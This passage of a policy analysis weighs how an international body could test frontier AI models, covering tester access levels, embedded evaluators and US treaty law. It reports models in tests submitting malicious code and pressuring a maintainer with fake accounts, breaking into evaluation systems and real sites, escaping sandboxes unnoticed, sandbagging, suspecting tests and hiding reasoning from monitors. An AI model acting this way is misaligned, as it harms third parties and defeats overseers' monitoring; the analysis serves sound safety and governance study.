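Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. According to Xiao, one of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had shocked Silicon Valley by September 2026 by coming so close to the best American models. If China later joined an agreement, its government could not recall such a model, and anyone with enough chips could still run it without its safeguards.

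Open models limit what a body without China could achieve. Suppose American approval delays Juniper from June to September, and a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model in July. The delay then keeps the dangerous abilities from criminals for one month instead of three, while Juniper's developer still loses three months of sales. Defenders can do a lot in a month, but the value of any delay depends on when an open model with the same abilities arrives, which a body of allies can't control.

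The same releases undercut Bessent's first aim for the dialogue, because the United States and China cannot keep a model away from non-state actors once its developer has released it for download. Xiao thinks misuse by non-state groups is the most promising subject for early cooperation. She suggests agreeing on protected kinds of infrastructure and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activity. These would set limits for governments but would not stop a criminal with a downloaded model. She puts testing before deployment and responsible release under a separate heading, the malfunction of frontier systems, but both would matter at least as much for preventing misuse.

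A useful agreement would require developers in both countries to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, and to withhold the weights if the model failed. China would give up more than the United States, because open models have won its companies users abroad, while most of the leading American models are closed. The rule would also apply to American companies such as OpenAI, which has published open weights. The Chinese government might accept the rule for the most dangerous abilities, because criminals in China can download Kimi K3 as easily as criminals in the United States can.

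A ban on all open models would be harder to defend. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to its developer or waiting for access. Restricting particular abilities would be better than restricting publication.

How much China's participation matters also depends on whether Chinese developers could keep up without American models to learn from. Some Americans suspect them of distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. If distillation explains most of their progress, slower frontier development in America would slow China as well, and leaving China out would matter less. If it explains little, Chinese developers will keep releasing open models whatever the allies decide.

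### Three possible memberships

A body could consist of the United States and its allies, the United States and China alone, or nearly every country. Each option would address only some of the administration's objections.

| Membership | American objections it removes or weakens | American objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Allies only | Chinese influence over standards; rivals seeing American secrets | Chinese companies keep working during any delay; foreigners may still judge American models |
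| United States and China | Restraint on America alone; a majority of other countries outvoting it | Cheating; leaks to a rival; developers elsewhere |
| Universal | Developers moving to countries outside the rules | Control by foreign institutions; slow decisions; cheating and leaks |

A body limited to allies would suit work that depends on trust. Members could share the details of a dangerous test, recognise one another's results and let scientists visit one another's laboratories. Since Chinese companies would remain outside, the body's tests would have to be short.

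An agreement between the United States and China would address the fear of losing the race, because neither would have to slow down alone. The United States could block decisions it disliked, which it could not do in the General Assembly. But the agreement would need the strongest verification of the three options, because these two governments have the most to hide from each other. It would also leave everyone else free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years before someone else did.

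They would therefore start with the United States and China in charge and bring in other countries over time, using offers of security and access to AI, or sanctions if those offers failed. The United States might accept this arrangement more readily than a UN agency. Britain and Norway would find it hard to accept, because they have done much of the work on international testing and would begin without a vote.

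Universal membership would leave the fewest gaps in coverage and give poorer countries a say. But it would come closest to the "globalist scheme" that Trump rejects. The United States would have one vote among more than 190 unless it won a veto. A universal body could collect incident reports and help countries that lack their own testers, because neither task requires members to reveal how their best models work.

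This work could be split among several arrangements. The United States could test models with its allies, exchange warnings with China and report incidents to a body open to all countries. If China later proved reliable in exchanging warnings, the two countries could try inspecting one large data centre each. If it did not, the United States could still continue testing with its allies.

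## Whether outsiders could test American models safely and usefully

If the United States kept testing models with its allies, it would have to decide how much allied scientists could see. Testers who see a lot could take American secrets home or lose them to hackers, but those who see little may produce unreliable results. UK AISI says that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so even well-informed testers might not be able to justify approving or refusing a model.

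### Five levels of access

The simplest test is to send questions to the finished model as a customer would, which shows what help a member of the public could get. UK AISI, for example, measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak that works across many kinds of request. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

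A hostile member of a testing body would gain almost nothing from questioning a model already on sale. But if it could question Juniper in April, two months before release, it would have a capable hacking assistant before defenders had patched the flaws Juniper could find. It could also use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation, but that takes far more answers than most tests produce, so the developer could guard against this by capping the number of questions.

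When a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester learns nothing about whether the model could have helped. Developers therefore give some testers a version without safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that specialists in hacking and biology tested its models with and without safeguards. A hostile state could use the version without safeguards to attack real targets. The developer can reduce this risk by running the model on its own computers and recording every question.

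However, a government's test questions can be secret too, as the NSA's hacking tests are. A detailed question about a pathogen reveals what the government's scientists know. OpenAI has agreed to retain no data from some tests, but a developer that keeps no record cannot check afterwards whether a tester misused the model. For each test, a body with foreign members would have to choose whether to protect the government's secrets or the developer's.

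The third level is the reasoning that many models write out, step by step, before they answer. Testers can read it for signs of deception or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). UK AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but saw no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A rival would value the reasoning more than the answers, because it could train its own model to imitate the steps.

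Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In the spring, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models still relied on it for hard tasks, which made monitoring likely to work. UK AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on mathematics problems without letting it write down its working. The model solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only six-minute problems, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so for tens of thousands of words.

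Testers could look instead at a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it works. Some patterns in these numbers correlate with deception, or with suspicion of being tested, even when the model writes nothing about either. Researchers can suppress such a pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. The results are hard to interpret because a pattern that appears during deception may also appear when the model writes a crime story. A rival who saw the internal states would also learn about the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers.

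The last level of access is to the model's weights. A tester who has them can retrain the model to find out the worst a thief could do with it. But a hostile member that copied the weights would have the whole product permanently.

Few tests require a developer to hand over a model's weights. Before publishing an open model called gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible and asked outside experts to check the method and results. OpenAI did the retraining itself because few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary computers and skills. The experts reviewed the work for several weeks and found gaps. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Foreign scientists could review Juniper in the same way without having a copy of its weights.

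### Keeping secrets in the building

Most of the protections a government would want already exist in contracts between companies and private evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such contract. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, work at OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest, and Transluce accepts no payment.

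An international body could use similar rules, with the American government doing the background checks. The rules would need to limit rejections, or the government could turn down every competent tester. The body might propose ten people for a team of five and let the United States choose among them. The United States already forbids chemical weapons inspectors to take samples out of the country, and the equivalent for AI would be to keep all transcripts on the developer's computers.

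These rules protect files much better than ideas, because a tester could easily remember a training trick that fits in one sentence but could not memorise a model's weights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists among its protocols disclosing conflicts and waiting before taking a job with a competitor. Both would help with private evaluators but would do little to stop a government scientist from reporting to an intelligence service. The best protection is to keep foreign testers away from training methods unless their question concerns training, which it does not in most tests for hacking or biological weapons.

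The body could also publish conclusions without the raw data, but its members would then have to trust the people who saw it. The contract with Transluce offers a partial solution. OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete version. Similarly, CAISSI could receive the international body's complete report on Juniper, and the other members a redacted one. If the body also told those members whether the redacted parts mattered, they would at least know how much they were taking on trust.

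### The evaluators who moved in

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators into their offices in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that companies had pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. So the administration supports outside assessment when American companies choose the assessors.

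Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal states.

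| Evaluators | Staff and time | Subject | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models | Certain sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
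| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, but METR could still disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. In its public risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR gave the public some information about the speed-up by publishing a figure of 1.97, which it calculated from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

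OpenAI's terms disappointed people who remembered Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

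An international body should worry most about Transluce's restriction on internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. A body allowed to report only on released models could not have reported on the models that mattered most that summer.

The companies also chose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, funded by fees from developers that opt in. The clearinghouse could accredit Japanese or British laboratories on the same terms as American ones, bringing foreign testers into American companies without an international organisation. Congress would probably insist on an American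 majority among the auditors, but it would be choosing from people whose work it could inspect.

### Britain's testing record

UK AISI's record is the best evidence on whether a foreign government can test American models safely. Leading developers have let it test models before release since 2023, as Stan notes, apart from the dispute in September 2026. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No leak of a developer's weights or trade secrets from the institute has become public. A careful spy would leave no public trace, so a leak may still have occurred, but the companies had good reason to end the voluntary arrangement if they suspected one.

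The institute has had more trouble containing the models than keeping information about them confidential. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute's July tests of Mythos 5 went wrong in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody suffered real harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic notes that the institute's hacking tests no longer have internet access by default.

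A different failure is more relevant to secrecy. A mistake in the set-up had made a hacking test impossible to solve, and during the test a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems. UK AISI received a security alert and no information leaked. But an institute that tests every company's models holds secrets from all of them, so if one developer's model got in, it could expose another developer's secrets. An international body would hold even more secrets, and should keep each company's files on separate machines.

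Private testers have made similar mistakes. All four of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI describes a test by the company Irregular in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The test was mistakenly connected to the internet, and OpenAI's model broke into the real site. An American ban on foreign testers would have prevented none of these accidents, but requiring every test environment to pass a security inspection might have prevented most of them.

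### When the model suspects a test

Even with good access and tight security, outside testers would face the problem that models may behave differently when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. Good results under those conditions would show that a model can behave as intended, but not that it usually does.

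A good test result is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. If testers run a model 1,000 times and see no serious misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of those runs, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The limit then rises to about three in 40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times higher. The testers would need 25,000 runs to bring it back to 0.3%, and even then the model might have suspicions that it never wrote down.

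The calculation is too pessimistic if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Suspicion also affects some tests more than others. It can lead a model to hide an ability but not to fake one it lacks, so if Juniper breaks into a well-protected practice network, the testers learn that it can do so, even if it suspected a test.

UK AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model, which had its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A second new model, which the institute identifies only by a code name, succeeded in 32% of its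 attempts. The monitor caught nearly every case that needed the most complicated actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring models possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

METR's October review examined Anthropic's argument about the risk from its models instead of testing the models. The company had concluded that, as of July, they posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"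 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed what they wrote, but it made no redactions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company may underestimate how often models suspect they are being tested.

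With deeper access, METR could be more specific about another risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from AI-driven research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### A measurement and a verdict

A body that only measures can use all of these results. It could tell its members that undetected escapes had risen from under 15% to 45% of attempts, describe the sandbox, and let each government decide what to do. It could also report that most of METR's reassurance about Anthropic depended on the models' limited abilities, so members would know to check again when the next model arrived.

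An approving body has to use the same evidence to decide whether to approve a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one frontier model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The test fails 30 of these and 95 safe ones, so about three in four refusals are mistakes. Among the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.3%. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 2.3%, which is very useful to know but not enough to certify the model as safe.

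An American president would find the mistaken refusals hardest to accept, especially if foreign officials made them. Supporters of approval power can reply that a refusal delays a company by some months, whereas one dangerous model could kill many people. If so, three mistaken refusals for every correct one may be well worth accepting. But the body would have to persuade the United States that its tests were at least that accurate, and nobody has measured how often existing alignment tests miss a dangerous model.

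The body could do better by refusing models only on strong evidence of danger, such as a working attack, and otherwise setting conditions that inspectors can check. METR reports that earlier in 2026 one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The body could require Anthropic to fix such weaknesses without deciding whether the model itself was trustworthy.

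### Faster models, slower tests

If an international body had to complete a study as long as METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic before each release, and could start only when the model was finished, the next model would be almost ready by the time the body approved the last one. METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, just over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 12 weeks later on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 in November.

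Even METR's lighter review in October appeared 97 days after the date on which it judged the models, and Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. A late report can still help a body that measures models by revealing a trend or a bad habit at a company, but it is useless to a body that approves them.

Outside evaluators usually get much less time before a release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), two companies reported that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator was "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks", respectively. The American framework allows the government up to 30 days. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and some attempts to break the safeguards, but hardly enough for interviews, a search through training records and a second round of tests after the developer fixes a problem.

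More staff would help only a little, because some of this work has to happen in sequence. The work needs surprisingly few people anyway. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews. Studying one such question at six developers twice a year would take about seven full-time people. It might be harder to find seven people with the right skills whom a government would clear and a company would trust than to pay them.

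METR thinks assessing each company periodically is more promising than assessing each model at release. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI this way in early 2026, with access to their most capable internal models. It concluded that AI agents inside those companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. That conclusion also depended on how the companies used and monitored their models, so no test of a single finished model could have supported it.

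A body could therefore study Juniper's developer in the winter, while the model was still in training, and spend only two or three weeks on Juniper itself in May. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, and a second laboratory could repeat the May tests more easily than the winter study. If the US government did not want foreigners in the company's offices all winter, CAISI could do the long study and Britain or Japan could repeat the short tests. That would protect most of the secrets, but the allies would be relying on an American institution for the part of the work that found the most.

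## How the United States joins and leaves international bodies

President Trump could send CAISI's scientists to test a model with British and Japanese colleagues without asking Congress. He would need at least a new law to give foreign inspectors a right to enter OpenAI's offices, and a treaty would need the votes of up to 67 senators. Leaving is much easier, because presidents have usually withdrawn from agreements of every kind on their own authority.

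### Four ways to join

The Constitution describes only one of the four legal routes into an international body, the Article II treaty. The president negotiates and signs a text, two thirds of the senators present consent to it, and the president then ratifies it. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that senators can attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

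The United States customarily uses treaties for arms control, mutual defence and extradition. When the Senate consented to several arms control treaties, it declared that agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" must come to it as treaties. A frontier model is not obviously an armament, but a cap on training would limit the models that the NSA and the armed forces can use. Senators would therefore have a good argument for a treaty vote on a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

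Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the World Trade Organization this way. No court has settled which agreements must be treaties, and a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to NAFTA as a political question. Congress can also approve agreements in advance, as it did in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. A similar law could let the Commerce Department recognise test results from any country whose laboratories met set standards, without a new vote for each country.

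A president can also make a binding agreement without either vote. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, and Lawfare classes it as a sole executive agreement. The president still needs some legal power to carry out his promises. He could promise to warn other governments about AI incidents that American officials learn of, but he could not safely promise that Juniper's developer would submit to testing, because no federal law requires it to. An administration might try to force the company with export controls, as it did with Fable in June, but the legal basis would be just as shaky.

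The last route is for agencies to make a non-binding arrangement themselves, as with the Network. Since September 2023 the executive branch has had to report significant non-binding arrangements to Congress, but Mulligan notes an exemption for arrangements made under defence or intelligence authorities. Congress might therefore learn of a testing arrangement between CAISI and Britain but not of a similar one made by the NSA.

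| Route | Votes in Congress | Money | How a later president leaves | Functions it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of senators present | Congress must appropriate it | Usually alone, after any notice period | All four, but verification and approval need an American law too |
| Agreement approved by both chambers | Majorities in both, and usually 60 senators to end debate | The same law can authorise dues, and Congress must then appropriate them | Usually alone, unless the law sets terms | All four, though senators may insist on a treaty for limits on training |
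| Executive agreement | None | Existing budgets | Alone | Comparing tests, and standards that agencies already have power to apply |
| Non-binding arrangement | None | Existing agency budgets | Stops taking part | Comparing tests, voluntary standards, and checks that companies agree to |

State Department rules list eight factors for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement, including whether the agreement creates risks for the whole nation, affects state laws or needs new legislation. A joint testing exercise would do none of these, but a body with approval power would do all three, especially if its decisions overrode California law.

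### Eleven Republicans

The Democratic caucus will have 56 seats in the new Senate (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), which leaves 44 Republicans. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, so 11 Republicans would have to vote for it even if the whole Democratic caucus did. If Trump negotiated a treaty and every Republican supported it, he would still need 23 votes from the Democratic caucus.

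Each Democrat who votes against a treaty raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If six Democrats rejected it because it fell short of the ban on superintelligence that Sanders wants, the other 50 would need 17 Republicans. Absences would lower the requirement slightly, from 67 votes to 65 if three senators missed the vote.

Eleven Republicans are a quarter of the party's senators. The table applies Republican support for three earlier treaties to the new Senate and assumes that all 56 Democrats vote yes. New START was a 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia.

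| Treaty | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 Republicans | Total votes in the new Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 | 23 | 79 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1999 | 4 of 55 | 3 | 59 |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 42 | 14 | 70 |

An AI treaty could therefore pass with less Republican support than New START had. But the parties have moved further apart since 2010, and only the president can send a treaty to the Senate. All three votes took place under Democratic presidents. Republicans might be more willing to support a treaty that Trump negotiated with Xi, and many Democrats have already asked for one.

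An agreement approved by both chambers would need a majority in the House, which Democrats will control, and 60 votes in the Senate, which would require only four Republicans. A treaty would require 11 Republican senators, which is a strong reason to use an ordinary law wherever the Senate will accept it.

### Foreign decisions and foreign searches

If a treaty gave an international board in Geneva the power to block Juniper's release, the developer would have several good legal arguments against it. Under the Constitution, Congress makes federal law, and officials who exercise significant federal authority must be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. A board of foreign officials would meet neither requirement. The developer might also be unable to sue the board, because international organisations often have immunity in American courts.

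Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether the United States can give a foreign body the power to make binding decisions, by ruling that such decisions have no direct force in American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court considered limits on the pesticide methyl bromide that countries had agreed to after adopting the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It treated the limits as political commitments that American courts could not enforce. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas courts, and that the president could not make it binding with a memorandum.

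The usual remedy is for an American agency to act on an international finding under American law. This can give the finding a lot of force. If the older UN drug treaties require countries to control a drug, a 1970 statute requires the attorney general to control it too, without making the findings that American law normally demands.

Congress could similarly tell an AI regulator to suspend a model for 30 days whenever the international body reported a serious danger, and then to make its own decision. Foreign experts would have real influence, but an American official would still answer to the courts and voters for that decision.

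The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. International inspectors therefore need the owner's consent or, in most cases, a warrant from an American judge.

### The nuclear agency

The United States joined the IAEA quickly, partly because membership required little at home. Governments signed the agency's statute in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. The statute provided for inspections of projects the agency assisted and activities governments asked it to inspect, so joining did not open American weapons plants or power stations to inspectors.

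The Senate consented by 67 votes to 19, on the understanding that it would also vote on any amendment to the statute. If the agency adopted an amendment that the Senate had rejected, the United States would leave. Senators who worry that an AI body would gradually acquire new powers could ask for the same protection.

The United States later volunteered to let the IAEA inspect its civilian nuclear facilities, under an agreement that took effect in 1980. The agreement excludes activities with "direct national security significance". A further agreement, the US Additional Protocol, gives the agency more information and wider access, but it keeps the national security exclusion and lets American officials restrict what inspectors see at the sites they visit.

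Even with these protections, the Protocol took ten and a half years to come into force. The United States signed it in June 1998, the Senate consented in March 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in December 2006, and the Protocol took effect in January 2009. An AI agreement signed in 2027 that took as long would take effect in 2037.

The exclusion did little harm to the nuclear agreement, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors there are not looking for a secret bomb. Their visits mostly reassure countries without nuclear weapons that American industry shares some of the burden that inspections place on their own.

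An AI body's inspectors would come to the United States to examine some of the world's most capable models, and an equally broad exclusion could leave them with very little to examine. The Defense Department buys models from several frontier developers, so a president could plausibly say that Juniper had direct national security significance. A workable exclusion would have to cover classified uses of a model without covering the model itself.

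### The chemical weapons bargain

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI than the IAEA because the convention's inspectors visit privately owned American plants. The United States signed it in January 1993. The Senate consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention came into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

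Senators and the administration had bargained for months over 33 conditions and agreed on 28, according to a speech in the Congressional Record on GovInfo. The Senate struck out the other five, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. In *To the Senate of the United States* (White House, 1997), President Clinton welcomed the result and said he would carry out the conditions.

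The U.S. Senate's resolution on ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) contains conditions that address many of the objections to an AI body. Samples that inspectors collected in the United States could not go to a foreign laboratory. American dues could not exceed $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation. If an employee of the treaty organisation leaked an American company's secrets and caused it losses, the organisation would have to waive that person's legal immunity or lose half of the American contribution. Nothing in the convention could require action that the Constitution forbids.

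Congress wrote the rules for chemical inspections into law in 1998. Suppose it copied them for an international AI body that wanted to inspect Juniper's developer, and gave CAISSI the role that the US National Authority has in chemical inspections.

The body would first notify CAISSI, since CounselStack's *Authority to conduct inspections* shows that every chemical inspection requires the National Authority's permission. The president could reject an inspector who posed a risk to national security or the economy, and the text on GovInfo bars courts from reviewing that objection. Juniper's developer could then refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", in the words of the warrant rules on GovInfo.

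If it refused, the government could ask a judge for an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection, which a country demands because it suspects a violation, the judge would need probable cause, as in a criminal case. Even then, the president could deny the inspection if he decided it might threaten national security.

Two of these rules would work badly for AI. First, the chemical law bars inspectors from seeing research data unless the convention requires access to it. A chemical inspector can test what is in a tank without reading the laboratory's notebooks, but an AI inspector needs test logs and training records, which are research data. Second, the law does not allow a warrant for most kinds of plant once they have had more than one routine inspection in a calendar year. Anthropic introduced four Mythos models between April and November 2026, so inspectors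 who needed a warrant to inspect each one would have missed at least two.

Other countries can also copy American exemptions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* warns that they could refuse an inspection requested by the United States or stop inspectors from analysing samples elsewhere. The risk would be greater in an AI agreement with China. If Trump could keep inspectors out of any American data centre on national security grounds, Xi would want the same right, and Americans would lose their best way of checking whether China was keeping its promises.

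The Senate insisted on voting on amendments to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. When a chemical is added to the control lists in the convention's annex, however, the president only has to notify Congress, report on the effects and consult the Senate. An AI treaty could put its tests and thresholds in a similar annex. Otherwise, adding a test of a model's hacking ability might require 67 Senate votes each time.

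### The test ban's defeat

In 1996 President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have banned all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to be sure they worked.

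The Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier despite weak verification. In its resolution, it mentioned the intelligence community's "low level of confidence" in its ability to monitor compliance. But Congress had already ordered the destruction of the American chemical stockpile in a 1985 law, so the United States was giving up little that it still wanted. The test ban would have removed the option to test nuclear weapons, which many senators thought the country might need.

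A cap on training runs would resemble the test ban, because companies and the armed forces want better models and could not be sure that China was complying. Compulsory tests of whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons would resemble the chemical case if Congress had already required them at home. The agreement would then mainly bring other countries up to the American standard.

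The Senate's handling of the test ban treaty also hurt its chances. After the treaty had sat in committee for two years, Republican leaders scheduled a vote with less than two weeks' notice. Sixty-two senators asked to postpone the vote, without success. The schedule left no time for the months of bargaining that had produced the conditions on the chemical weapons treaty.

After the defeat, the United States kept helping to pay for the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations, whose data American scientists use. Joint AI testing could similarly continue after the Senate rejected an AI treaty, as long as Congress funded it.

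### Leaving

The Constitution has no procedure for leaving a treaty. During the twentieth century, presidents began to withdraw routinely on their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Congress has tried to restrain them. In 2019, for example, it required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. Trump began the withdrawal in 2020 without giving that notice, and the Justice Department argued that Congress had no power to require it.

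In 2023 Congress prohibited presidents from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO, unless the Senate or Congress as a whole approves. Congress could protect membership of an AI body in the same way. But courts have not decided whether such a law is valid, and they might never do so, because few people could show that a withdrawal had injured them personally. So even with such a law, other governments would have to assume that the next president could leave.

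A notice period can still preserve membership if a new president takes office before it ends. The 1948 law that allowed the United States to join the World Health Organization (WHO) requires a year's notice before leaving. Trump gave notice in 2020, but Joe Biden took office during the notice period and cancelled the withdrawal. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and with no presidential election due during the notice period, the United States left a year later. He accused the WHO of mishandling the Covid-19 pandemic, failing to reform, yielding to political influence and charging the United States far more than China.

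The United States is also leaving UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for the third time. It left in 1984, rejoined in 2003, left again during Trump's first term and returned in 2023. The State Department announced the latest withdrawal in July 2025, and it takes effect at the end of December 2026. The department objected to UNESCO's support for "divisive" causes, its admission of Palestine and its "globalist" agenda. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but the agency does not test models.

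On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the largest group of US departures, from 35 organisations outside the UN and 31 UN bodies. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that they operate contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called them redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, according to the American Society of International Law. For the UN bodies, leaving means ending participation and funding as far as the law allows. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) finds the practical effect hard to measure because the administration had already stopped working with some of the organisations.

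*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists no AI testing body. The closest organizations on the list are the Freedom Online Coalition, which defends human rights on the internet, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity, and the UN University, which does some research on AI. The list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for a body that only assesses the science of AI.

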